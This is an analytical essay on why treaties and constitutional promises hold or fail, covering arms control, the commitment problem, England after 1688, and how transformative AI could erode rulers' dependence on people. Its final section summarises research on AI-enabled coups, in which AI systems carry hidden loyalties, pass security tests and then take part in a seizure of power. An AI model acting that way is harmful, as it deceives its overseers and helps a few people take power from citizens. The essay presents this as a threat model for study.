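China promised Britain in the Joint Declaration of 1984 that Hong Kong would keep its legal system, freedoms and way of life for fifty years after the handover in 1997. The treaty set up no court to settle disputes. In 1984 Britain's economy was larger than China's, but by 2020 China's was about five times larger than Britain's. Hong Kong had also become less important to China. Its economy was about 18% the size of the mainland's in 1997 and less than 3% in 2020.

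China kept much of the bargain at first, although it repeatedly delayed fully democratic elections. In 2017 its foreign ministry said the declaration was a historical document with no practical significance. Armitage rejects this view because the text sets a term of fifty years. In 2020, after huge protests in Hong Kong, Beijing imposed a national security law that it used to jail opposition politicians and close newspapers. In 2021 it rewrote the election rules. Britain declared China in continuing breach but could do little beyond offering many Hong Kong residents a route to British citizenship.

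Xi Jinping took over in 2012, while the balance of power was also changing, so we can't separate the effects of the two changes in this case. It does show that a promise can fail without a change of regime.

In exchange for Ukraine giving up nuclear weapons, Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees" to avoid any duty to defend Ukraine. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

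Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. In March 2014 President Vladimir Putin suggested that the uprising in Kyiv might have created a new state, with which Russia had signed no agreements. This was legally wrong, because Ukraine was still the same state. Britain and the United States later sent Ukraine weapons and money worth tens of billions of dollars, although the 1994 Budapest Memorandum had only required them to consult and, if nuclear weapons were used or threatened against Ukraine, to seek help from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

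## Why have arms control treaties collapsed?

Most of the arms control treaties that have ended since the 1920s ended lawfully, when a party gave the required notice or the treaty expired. Usually the treaty had begun to restrict one party in something it now cared about, often its rivalry with a country that had never signed. Changes of leadership then affected the timing. The collapse of the Soviet Union was the most radical political change in this history, yet the treaties on missile defence, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe all lasted at least another decade.

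### The Washington and London naval treaties

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. The Washington Naval Treaty (1922), which France and Italy also signed, limited each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. No ship of either type could exceed 35,000 tons.

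Japan had wanted 70% of the American total, or 367,500 tons. The difference between 60% and 70% was only one and a half of the largest battleships, but it mattered to Japanese planners, who believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be 1.5 times as large as the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70%, which was too small to attack, but 1.67 times at 60%, which was large enough. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that Japan's chief negotiator, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% but asked for something in return. The treaty therefore barred the United States from building new bases or fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, so its fleet would have had to fight far from a major dockyard.

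The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Japan's cabinet again decided to ask for 70% of American tonnage. Japan got about 70% in these ships overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers.

Many Japanese officers thought even this was too little. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the growing opposition to limits, especially on the Naval General Staff. An ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in November 1930, weeks after the London treaty took effect, and naval officers murdered a later prime minister in 1932. Treaty opponents then pushed many treaty supporters out of the navy. Japan's 1889 constitution stayed in force throughout, so control of policy changed greatly without a formal change of regime.

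On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington naval treaty. The treaty ran until the end of 1936 and would have continued after that if nobody had given two years' notice. In a note to Washington, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan explained that it wanted to end the ratio system. According to the newspaper report *Naval Treaty Denounced*, Ambassador Saito said that Japan would discard half its navy if all three powers accepted a common upper limit. In a telegram, the State Department acknowledged that Japan's withdrawal was legal, unlike its earlier violation of a treaty on China.

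The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries needed equal security, which did not mean equal armaments. The arithmetic partly supports him, though no single ratio could have made both countries feel safe. If both navies had 315,000 tons and the United States kept a third of its fleet in the Atlantic, it would have 210,000 tons in the Pacific. Japan's fleet would be 1.5 times as large, exactly the margin Japanese planners thought an attacker needed.

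The old ratio was generous to Japan relative to the size of its economy, which was about a sixth of America's in 1922 and a little over a fifth by 1934. But a fixed ratio would have kept Japan's navy smaller than America's however much its economy grew. The ratio was also about to matter more. The United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, but in March 1934 Congress authorised building up to the treaty limits.

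Leaving the treaty made Japan's position worse. In 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. In 1940 Congress authorised a 70% increase in the American fleet, and Japanese planners expected Japan's fleet to be only about 30% of the size of America's by 1944. A rising power can therefore reject a limit that serves it fairly well, especially if its leaders care about status or overestimate how well they would do in an arms race.

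### Missile defence and conventional forces in Europe

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. If neither side could block a nuclear attack, neither would need to keep adding missiles to get through the other's defences. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the ABM Treaty lasted because it appealed simultaneously to people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side.

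By 2001 Russia's economy was about 3% the size of America's at market exchange rates, and American officials worried more about North Korea, which had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush, who had campaigned for missile defence, gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

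Withdrawing from the ABM Treaty did the United States, the stronger side, little harm at first but probably a good deal more later. Russia could initially do little beyond abandoning START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect. But it went on to develop weapons designed to get past American defences. One of them, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile, flew 14,000 kilometres in a test in October 2025, by Russia's account.

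The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, set equal limits for the two alliances, such as 20,000 tanks and 20,000 artillery pieces each between the Atlantic and the Urals. The parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and most of its members later joined NATO, so the limits no longer balanced two opposing blocs. A revised version with national limits, signed in 1999, never took effect because NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004 without ever joining the treaty, which left NATO free in principle to station any number of tanks there.

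Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2007, although the treaty had no provision for this. The treaty stayed legally in force for nearly sixteen more years while Russia, which had the largest army in Europe, ignored it. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended their participation too.

### Intermediate-range missiles and Open Skies

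The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites for another decade. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own.

China was free to build such missiles and built many. In 2017 the commander of US forces in the Pacific said more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. The Trump administration gave notice in February 2019, citing Russia's violation, and the treaty ended six months later. Russia has since fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, with conventional warheads at Ukraine, and has stationed Oreshniks in Belarus.

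The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 gave each party a quota of unarmed flights over the others' territory to photograph their forces, but it did not limit weapons. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and Russia left in December 2021. American satellites could already photograph most of what the aircraft saw, so the United States lost less than its allies did. More than thirty states remain parties, but they can no longer fly over Russia, which was the main reason many of them joined.

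### New START and the end of nuclear limits

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It also provided for data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, and Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to it in early 2021, just before the treaty would have expired. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits.

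In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. By late September 2026 the Kremlin was complaining that talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

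Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, and that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. His omission may make talks on limits slightly more likely, but none were under way at the start of December.

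Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate the three arsenals as they stood in January 2026, just before the treaty expired.

| Country | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

These figures cannot show whether either side has exceeded the old limits. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and left out short-range weapons, while the table includes the bombs stored at air bases. The researchers estimate that Russian missiles carry about 1,596 warheads, slightly over the treaty's limit of 1,550. The difference is well within the estimate's uncertainty, and official data are no longer available to check it. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects the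 long decline in the world's total number of warheads to reverse in the coming years.

A nuclear treaty between the United States, Russia and China would raise the same problem as the naval ratios. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) attributes China's reluctance partly to the size of its stockpile, which is about a sixth of America's and a seventh of Russia's. Freezing all three stockpiles would fix the American, Russian and Chinese shares at roughly 5:6:0.8, far worse for China than 5:5:3 was for Japan. An equal limit would either let China build thousands of warheads or require the other two to scrap more than 80% of theirs. Trump says China has asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, but that would still leave the United States with nearly three times as many as China.

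### Landmines on Russia's border

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 states joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. Five of the parties that border Russia have now left, each after six months' notice.

| State | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
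| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension.

None of these decisions depended on a new government with new ideas. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to withdraw. The obvious cause was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where both armies have relied heavily on minefields. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the convention, but its border is in the Arctic and only about 200 kilometres long, while Finland's is more than 1,300.

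### Which explanation fits the cases?

The table sorts the cases by three possible causes. Some entries are debatable.

| Treaty | Shift in power between the parties | New weapon or outside power | Change in who governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Modest, towards Japan | Minor | Hardliners took over Japan's navy |
| ABM | Large, towards the US | North Korea | New US president |
| Conventional forces | Large, towards NATO | Baltic states | None |
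| INF | Modest | China, and a new Russian missile | New US president |
| Open Skies | Little | Better satellites | New US president |
| New START | Little | China | New US president |
| Landmines | Little | Russia | None |

Pressure from an outside power or a new weapon is the explanation that fits the most cases, but it is also the easiest to fit, because there is nearly always a new weapon or a country outside the treaty. It is most convincing for the landmine treaty, where the outside power had just invaded a neighbour, and for the INF Treaty, which prevented the United States from matching China's missiles.

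Shifts in power explain fewer cases and do not predict which side will leave. A rising power left the naval treaties, the stronger side left the ABM Treaty, and the side that had grown weaker left the treaty on conventional forces. A shift in either direction can leave a country with a deal it would no longer sign, as with the military alliances that Leeds and Savun studied.

Changes of government explain American behaviour better than Russian behaviour. The United States left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties under Republican presidents, and New START expired under another Republican administration. New START is the best evidence that the president mattered, because the first Trump administration left office without renewing it and Biden extended it within two weeks of taking office. But Biden did not rejoin Open Skies or try to restore the INF Treaty, so a government more favourable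 to arms control does not necessarily bring a treaty back. Putin, Russia's dominant leader since 2000, kept the treaty on conventional forces for years before suspending it, so a change of leader cannot explain Russia's exit.

The treaties also lost support in the 1990s, when many of the people who had favored binding treaties decided that voluntary measures and joint projects to secure weapons would reduce nuclear dangers faster, according to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019). The war in Ukraine then made cooperation much harder, although the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* says nuclear arms control was in trouble before the invasion.

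*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) offers a simpler explanation: Russia and China want to overturn the existing order, so they do not share America's interest in stability. Russia's record on the INF Treaty gives this some support. But the Soviet Union signed the ABM and INF treaties even though it also wanted to overturn the existing order. Rivals with opposed aims can both gain from spending less on weapons if each can tell whether the other is cheating.

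### Why inspection can make a deal impossible

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that checking for cheating can itself be dangerous. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information than keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides will arm even though a deal would leave both better off.

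Their model makes the first condition precise. A state that is thinking of cheating compares what it expects to gain by arming secretly with what it expects to lose if the other side finds out. Take invented numbers:

- Arming costs 1 unit and has a 20% chance of succeeding before the next inspection.
- Success is worth 35 units more than having no deal.
- Keeping the deal is worth 10 units more than having no deal.

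The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 35 − 1 = 6. The cheater loses the 10 units if it succeeds, because its new weapons become obvious, or if it fails and inspectors catch it. If inspectors detect a failed attempt with probability τ, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 10 = 2 + 8τ. Cheating has no net benefit if τ is at least 50%. But if the most intrusive inspections the state can safely allow would detect only 40% of failed attempts, no deal is possible.

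Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection posed no security risk to the inspected state, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is a commitment problem, because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns.

The historical evidence suggests that states are more likely to limit weapons when they can check compliance without revealing too much about their own forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction, so the Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, because a factory could switch from civilian to military aircraft, but Britain refused inspections for fear of revealing how weak its forces were. The first talks on intermediate-range missiles failed partly because the United States demanded inspections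 at any time and place, which it later realised it could not accept on its own soil. The second round succeeded with narrower inspections and a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

In Iraq, weapons inspections could endanger Saddam Hussein himself, because the office that had hidden his weapons programmes also guarded his life. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam, who had no banned weapons left, obstructed inspectors to protect his regime, and that his obstruction helped bring about the 2003 invasion.

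The theory is better at explaining why states sign so few treaties than why they leave the ones they have. No state left the Washington or ABM treaties because inspection had failed, and Coe and Vaynman themselves attribute the end of the naval treaties to political change in Germany and Japan. The theory fits New START better. When Putin suspended the treaty in 2023, he complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russia's bomber bases while asking to inspect them. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's bombers in 2025. Whether or not his complaint was sincere, war can make an inspection that both sides once thought safe look like help with targeting.

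Technology can make compliance easier or harder to verify. Satellites let the superpowers count missile silos without inspectors, which helped them reach their first agreements in 1972. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) discusses two difficulties with verifying limits on technologies that also have civilian uses. Inspectors struggle to tell military versions from civilian ones when they look alike, and inspecting a technology used throughout a country's economy and armed forces exposes many other secrets. A limit on advanced AI would probably face both difficulties.

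### Why have some weapons treaties lasted?

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and weapons tests on the continent and sets aside the parties' territorial claims. It lets the parties inspect any station at any time, which they would refuse at a missile base but can easily accept where they have few secrets. Britain and Argentina had overlapping claims but little to gain from a military base in Antarctica, and both stayed in the treaty when they went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

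The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. The treaty allows surprise inspections but lets the host cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, which reduces the risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. It also helped that powerful armies had better weapons. Syria's government, which was fighting for survival, kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

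A treaty can also last because nobody checks whether the parties obey it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any system of inspection. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries, ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the time until the Soviet state dissolved in 1991. The convention remained legally in force with its text unchanged, but it hardly restrained the Soviet Union.

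The treaties that have survived seem to be those in which most parties still have little use for what they gave up. This is close to saying that states keep the treaties they want to keep, but some signs of how much a state wants a weapon are visible in advance, such as a long border with a hostile neighbour or the lack of a good substitute. Whether a treaty is a total ban or has many members does not explain much, since the landmine convention is a total ban with many members.

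The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the hardest case for this view, because nuclear weapons are so valuable. Since 1970 it has allowed only five states to have them, a more unequal bargain than the 5:5:3 naval ratio, yet about 190 states have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Most other members have stayed, partly because their neighbours also went without the bomb. Many were also promised American or Soviet protection, and both superpowers put pressure on allies that considered building their own bombs. Inspectors mostly visit civilian reactors and fuel plants, where there are fewer military secrets.

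States have kept some promises in the Non-Proliferation Treaty better than others. Those without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and have largely kept that promise while the most powerful countries had reasons to enforce it. In return, the treaty's five nuclear states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. No one can force them to do so, and all five are now modernising their arsenals.

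## Why would an actor who has gained power keep an old promise?

An actor who has gained power will usually keep an old promise only if breaking it would leave the actor worse off. Political scientists call a rule self-enforcing if the powerful obey it for this reason. The nuclear states' promise to negotiate disarmament has mostly not been self-enforcing.

### The commitment problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that two states can end up fighting a war that leaves both worse off because one of them will later have reason to break a deal that both want now. This commitment problem doesn't require bad faith. In Fearon's argument, it arises even though both states understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change.

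In an example with invented numbers, two states share a territory that will yield 1 unit a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but the war destroys a fifth of its value. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only 30% from next year on.

- Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to the declining state and 2.4 to the rising one.
- A ten-year deal that splits the territory 60:40 is worth 6 and 4, so both prefer it to war.
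- Next year, however, the rising state could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year from fighting, which is more than the 0.4 it gets under the deal. It could then push the declining state down to 0.24 a year.

Even if the rising state gave up the whole territory for the first year, the declining state could count on only 1 + (9 × 0.24) = 3.16, so it would attack now. If its chance of winning were to fall only to 65%, it could count on 5.68 and would choose peace.

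Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power are behind three apparently different causes of war: fear of a rising rival, the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that bring future power, such as strategic territory. Powell adds that a state may also attack because arming itself forever to protect a deal would cost more than trying to remove the threat. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a state that is about to develop superintelligence.

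The same problem arises inside states. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use it to explain why Britain's elite extended the vote to poorer people in the nineteenth century, as Levinson (2011) recounts in *Parchment and Politics*. Crowds could threaten revolution, but a promise to redistribute wealth was not credible because the elite could break it once the crowds went home. Extending the vote gave the decision to people who wanted redistribution.

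Levinson objects that this only moves the problem. If the poor are too weak to defend redistribution, it is unclear how they can defend their right to vote. The same objection applies to any promise that relies on a court or a committee. After the Federalists lost the American election of 1800, they hoped to keep some influence through the judges they had appointed. Thomas Jefferson's party repealed the law that had created many of the judgeships and began impeaching Federalist judges.

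Levinson tentatively suggests that institutions are harder to overturn than single policies because they produce many decisions, and nobody knows in advance who will benefit from each. A party may therefore tolerate a court that rules against it today. This seems right as long as the party expects to need the court one day, but a ruler who never expects to lose power doesn't have that reason to tolerate it.

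### How much is continued cooperation worth?

A promise can survive without an enforcer if the two sides will keep dealing with each other. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 unit a year to a ruler, who values each year's benefits at 0.9 of the previous year's. This 0.9 is the discount factor, and it covers both impatience and the chance of losing power. The future is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. In general, a ruler keeps the promise if

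one-time gain from breaking it < c × δ / (1 − δ)

where c is the yearly value of cooperation and δ is the discount factor. A gain of 5 does not tempt this ruler, but several kinds of change would break the promise.

| Situation | Yearly value of cooperation | Discount factor | Value of the future | Gain from breaking | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 5 | Yes |
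| The partner becomes less useful | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5 | No |
| The ruler may soon lose power | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 | No |
| The partner has more to take | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 | No |

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives good historical parallels for two of these changes. Medieval kings mostly repaid their lenders, but some robbed them when a better source of money appeared. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Rulers also broke promises during major wars, because a king who might not survive cared less about future loans.

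The model assumes that the partner notices the breach and never cooperates again. If the partner has nowhere else to go and returns after two years, the ruler loses only 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so a gain of 5 leaves the ruler well ahead. The promise may also fail early if both sides can see the change coming. A partner who expects the ruler to break the promise next year will stop cooperating before then, which leaves the ruler little reason to keep it today.

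Salib and Goldstein use similar reasoning in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose letting AI systems make contracts and own property, so that humans and AI systems would both gain more from trade than from conflict.

### How a written limit can deter a ruler

A constitution can protect people by giving them a shared guide to when they should resist together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, starts from a simple society with a sovereign and two citizens.

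In a simple example of such a game, a ruler tries to take 3 units from each of two groups, A and B. A group loses 1 unit by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. Each cell shows what group A ends up with, followed by what group B ends up with.

| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | −1, −1 | −4, −3 |
| **A gives in** | −3, −4 | −3, −3 |

There are two stable outcomes. If each group expects the other to resist, both resist, and a ruler who foresees this leaves them alone. If each expects the other to give in, both give in, because resisting alone only adds to the loss. The groups' interests are the same in both outcomes, and only their expectations of each other differ.

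A written limit can change those expectations by giving everyone the same signal. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, calls this a focal-point effect, following the economist Thomas Schelling, and argues that political institutions in general rest on it. Clear rules should work best because violations are easy to recognize. Everyone can tell when a president limited to two terms starts a third, but people will disagree about whether a search was "unreasonable".

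A clever ruler will try to divide the groups. Suppose the ruler takes 3 from A and gives 1 of it to B. If B helps A resist, B loses 1 instead of gaining 1, so helping leaves it 2 worse off. But if the ruler picks a victim at random every year, each group loses an average of 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, protection from those future losses is worth 9 to B, well above the 2 it gives up by helping. If B is sure it will always be the favourite, however, it has no selfish reason to help.

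Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, add that a constitution must adapt, because economic and technological change can alter who gains from cooperating. It must also lower the stakes of politics, because people who fear losing what they value most may support a coup, as in Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973. Lowering the stakes can mean protecting an injustice. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* argues that the US Constitution's protection of private property reassured powerful people partly because it covered property in slaves.

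The theory explains how a constitution can restrain a ruler, but is much less useful for predicting when it will. Coordination among citizens and the lack of it are both stable outcomes, so the theory can explain either one afterwards. No one seems to know how to produce coordination reliably, either. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) notes that twenty years of attempts to establish the rule of law in poor countries and elsewhere had mostly failed. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that half of democratic constitutions fail within sixteen years.

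### Who else can make a ruler keep a promise?

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) argues that officials may refuse because they expect punishment after the ruler falls, or because they expect their colleagues to refuse too. If obeying an illegal order brings a gain of 1 and a later conviction brings a loss of 6, a selfish official should refuse once the chance of conviction exceeds one in six. Officials are therefore more likely to obey a ruler they expect to stay in power. Training officials to apply a rule can also help, because each then has more reason to expect the others to follow it.

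A ruler may even want supporters who can resist. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that supporters can believe a leader's promises only if they can jointly judge and remove a leader who cheats them. Someone who needs an army to win power thus has a reason to accept limits, although those limits may protect only the army.

Some rules create groups that benefit from them and so defend them. One of Levinson's examples is the American tax deduction for mortgage interest, which homeowners and lenders both defend. People also invest in learning how to use an institution, and they would lose that investment if it disappeared. This support usually takes years to develop, so a commitment made shortly before the transition may have little of it.

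Other partners may also stop trusting a ruler who breaks a promise. Suppose the original partner's cooperation is worth only 0.4 a year, but ten others contribute 0.1 each and would all leave after a breach. Future cooperation is then worth 12.6 to the ruler instead of 3.6, so the ruler keeps the promise. But this works only if the others see the breach as a warning about how the ruler will treat them. The United States broke many treaties with Native nations without losing its European treaty partners.

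People may obey a rule simply because they believe it is legitimate or have never considered an alternative. Levinson considers habit an important reason people comply, and James Madison thought that even the wisest government needed the veneration that comes with age. It is hard to tell how much belief alone affects compliance, since most long-lived rules also have people who profit from them. But belief could matter a great deal when a new ruler is strong enough to ignore everyone else, because it does not depend on anyone's ability to retaliate.

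Outside enforcers can also help, as Pinochet's arrest in London showed. But they need both the power to act and their own reason to use it, so relying on them raises the same question of why a powerful actor would uphold an old promise.

### England after 1688

England's Stuart kings always needed new loans, yet they treated their lenders badly. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but not the principal, which the lenders didn't get back until 1628. James also offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number, but he sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

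In 1688 James's grandson, James II, lost the throne to William of Orange and his wife Mary. The new settlement gave Parliament sole authority over new taxes, and Parliament soon gained the right to check how the government spent the money. The Crown also lost the power to dismiss judges at will.

North and Weingast give two reasons why the settlement enforced itself. Parliament had removed two kings, so its threat to remove another was credible. Parliament also gave William enough tax revenue for a major war against France, so he had less need to break the rules. A third condition was already in place. Unlike the kings of France and Spain, the Stuarts had lacked a standing army that could crush the first uprising against them in the 1640s.

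Lenders seem to have noticed. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 6–8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. From 1694 much of the borrowing went through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop its own payments if the government defaulted. Borrowing through the Bank made it harder for the government to cheat one group of lenders while borrowing from another.

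Parliament could in principle have cheated lenders itself. North and Weingast reply that Parliament represented people with wealth, and that taking property now required the Crown, Parliament and the courts to cooperate. Levinson finds Parliament's motives less obvious and cites research by David Stasavage showing that the government's credibility depended on which coalition controlled Parliament.

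Historians have raised other objections. Interest rates did not fall immediately. More than four years after the revolution, the government was still paying 14%. The earlier system had also allowed substantial borrowing, since Charles II borrowed over £1 million before he suspended repayments in 1672. The article *1688 and all that* argues that the events of 1688 had no obvious direct effect on property rights, and that financial and administrative reforms driven by war may have mattered more.

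These objections weaken the claim that the settlement suddenly made all property secure, but they count less against the narrower claim that lenders came to trust the government. According to *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Parliament had often asserted its power over taxation since 1603, and the Crown had repeatedly evaded it. That power probably became effective because the king now needed money that only Parliament could provide.

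### A checklist for future rulers

These questions apply to any actor that might hold power, whether a president, a company or an AI system. A promise can survive even if some of the answers are unfavourable. But if several of the reasons for keeping it depend on the same thing, such as the ruler's need for soldiers, they can all disappear at once.

1. **Need:** Does the actor still need something from the people it made the promise to, and could it get that elsewhere?
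2. **Temptation:** How much would it gain at once by breaking the promise?
3. **Time:** Does it expect to hold power long enough to miss the lost cooperation?
4. **Safety:** Can it keep the promise without risking its survival or what it values most?
5. **Clarity:** Would people notice a breach and agree that it was one?
6. **Joint resistance:** Would people whom the breach did not hurt join in, for fear of being next?
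7. **Agents:** Does the actor depend on officials or soldiers who could refuse, and do they expect to answer for what they do?
8. **Beneficiaries:** Does an organised group with money, votes or skills profit from the rule?
9. **Reputation:** Would others trust the actor less, and does it need their trust?
10. **Belief:** Do the actor and its agents think they ought to obey?
11. **Outside enforcement:** Is anyone else both able and willing to punish a breach?
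12. **Adaptation:** Can the parties lawfully adjust the promise when circumstances change?

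## What would transformative AI change about the conditions that keep commitments in force?

Transformative AI would mainly weaken the promises that rulers keep because they need other people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. These people would lose that leverage if AI systems replaced them, although probably not all at once.

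### Soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers

Soldiers largely decided whether the constitutions of Nepal and Madagascar survived in 2025. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power without soldiers' support, even in an established democracy. A president or general could replace people with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later buys, and those systems could pass every security test and then take part in a coup. A few insiders could also keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, planning and weapons design.

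The threat of later punishment can make a human official refuse an illegal order, but it may have no effect on an AI system. The system might refuse only if its developers had trained it to obey the law.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that needs no coup. It argues that states treat their citizens tolerably well largely because they depend on those citizens. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and governments tax that income. If AI does most of the work, governments will tax AI profits instead and lose a reason to care whether people are educated, healthy or content. They may come to resemble states that are funded by oil and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Automated police could stop protests before they grew, and AI might draft laws too complicated for people to understand. Nobody has to plan this, because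 each company and government automates to keep up with its rivals.

Elections could continue, and the right to vote would remain law with its wording unchanged, but it would lose most of its effect. According to Kulveit and colleagues, paying everyone an income from AI profits would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on the state for money. England's Parliament could restrain William of Orange because he depended on Parliament for money.

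*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because people who are losing their jobs will still have votes for a while and could use them to slow AI down. But a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and AI companies will have plenty of money for lobbying.

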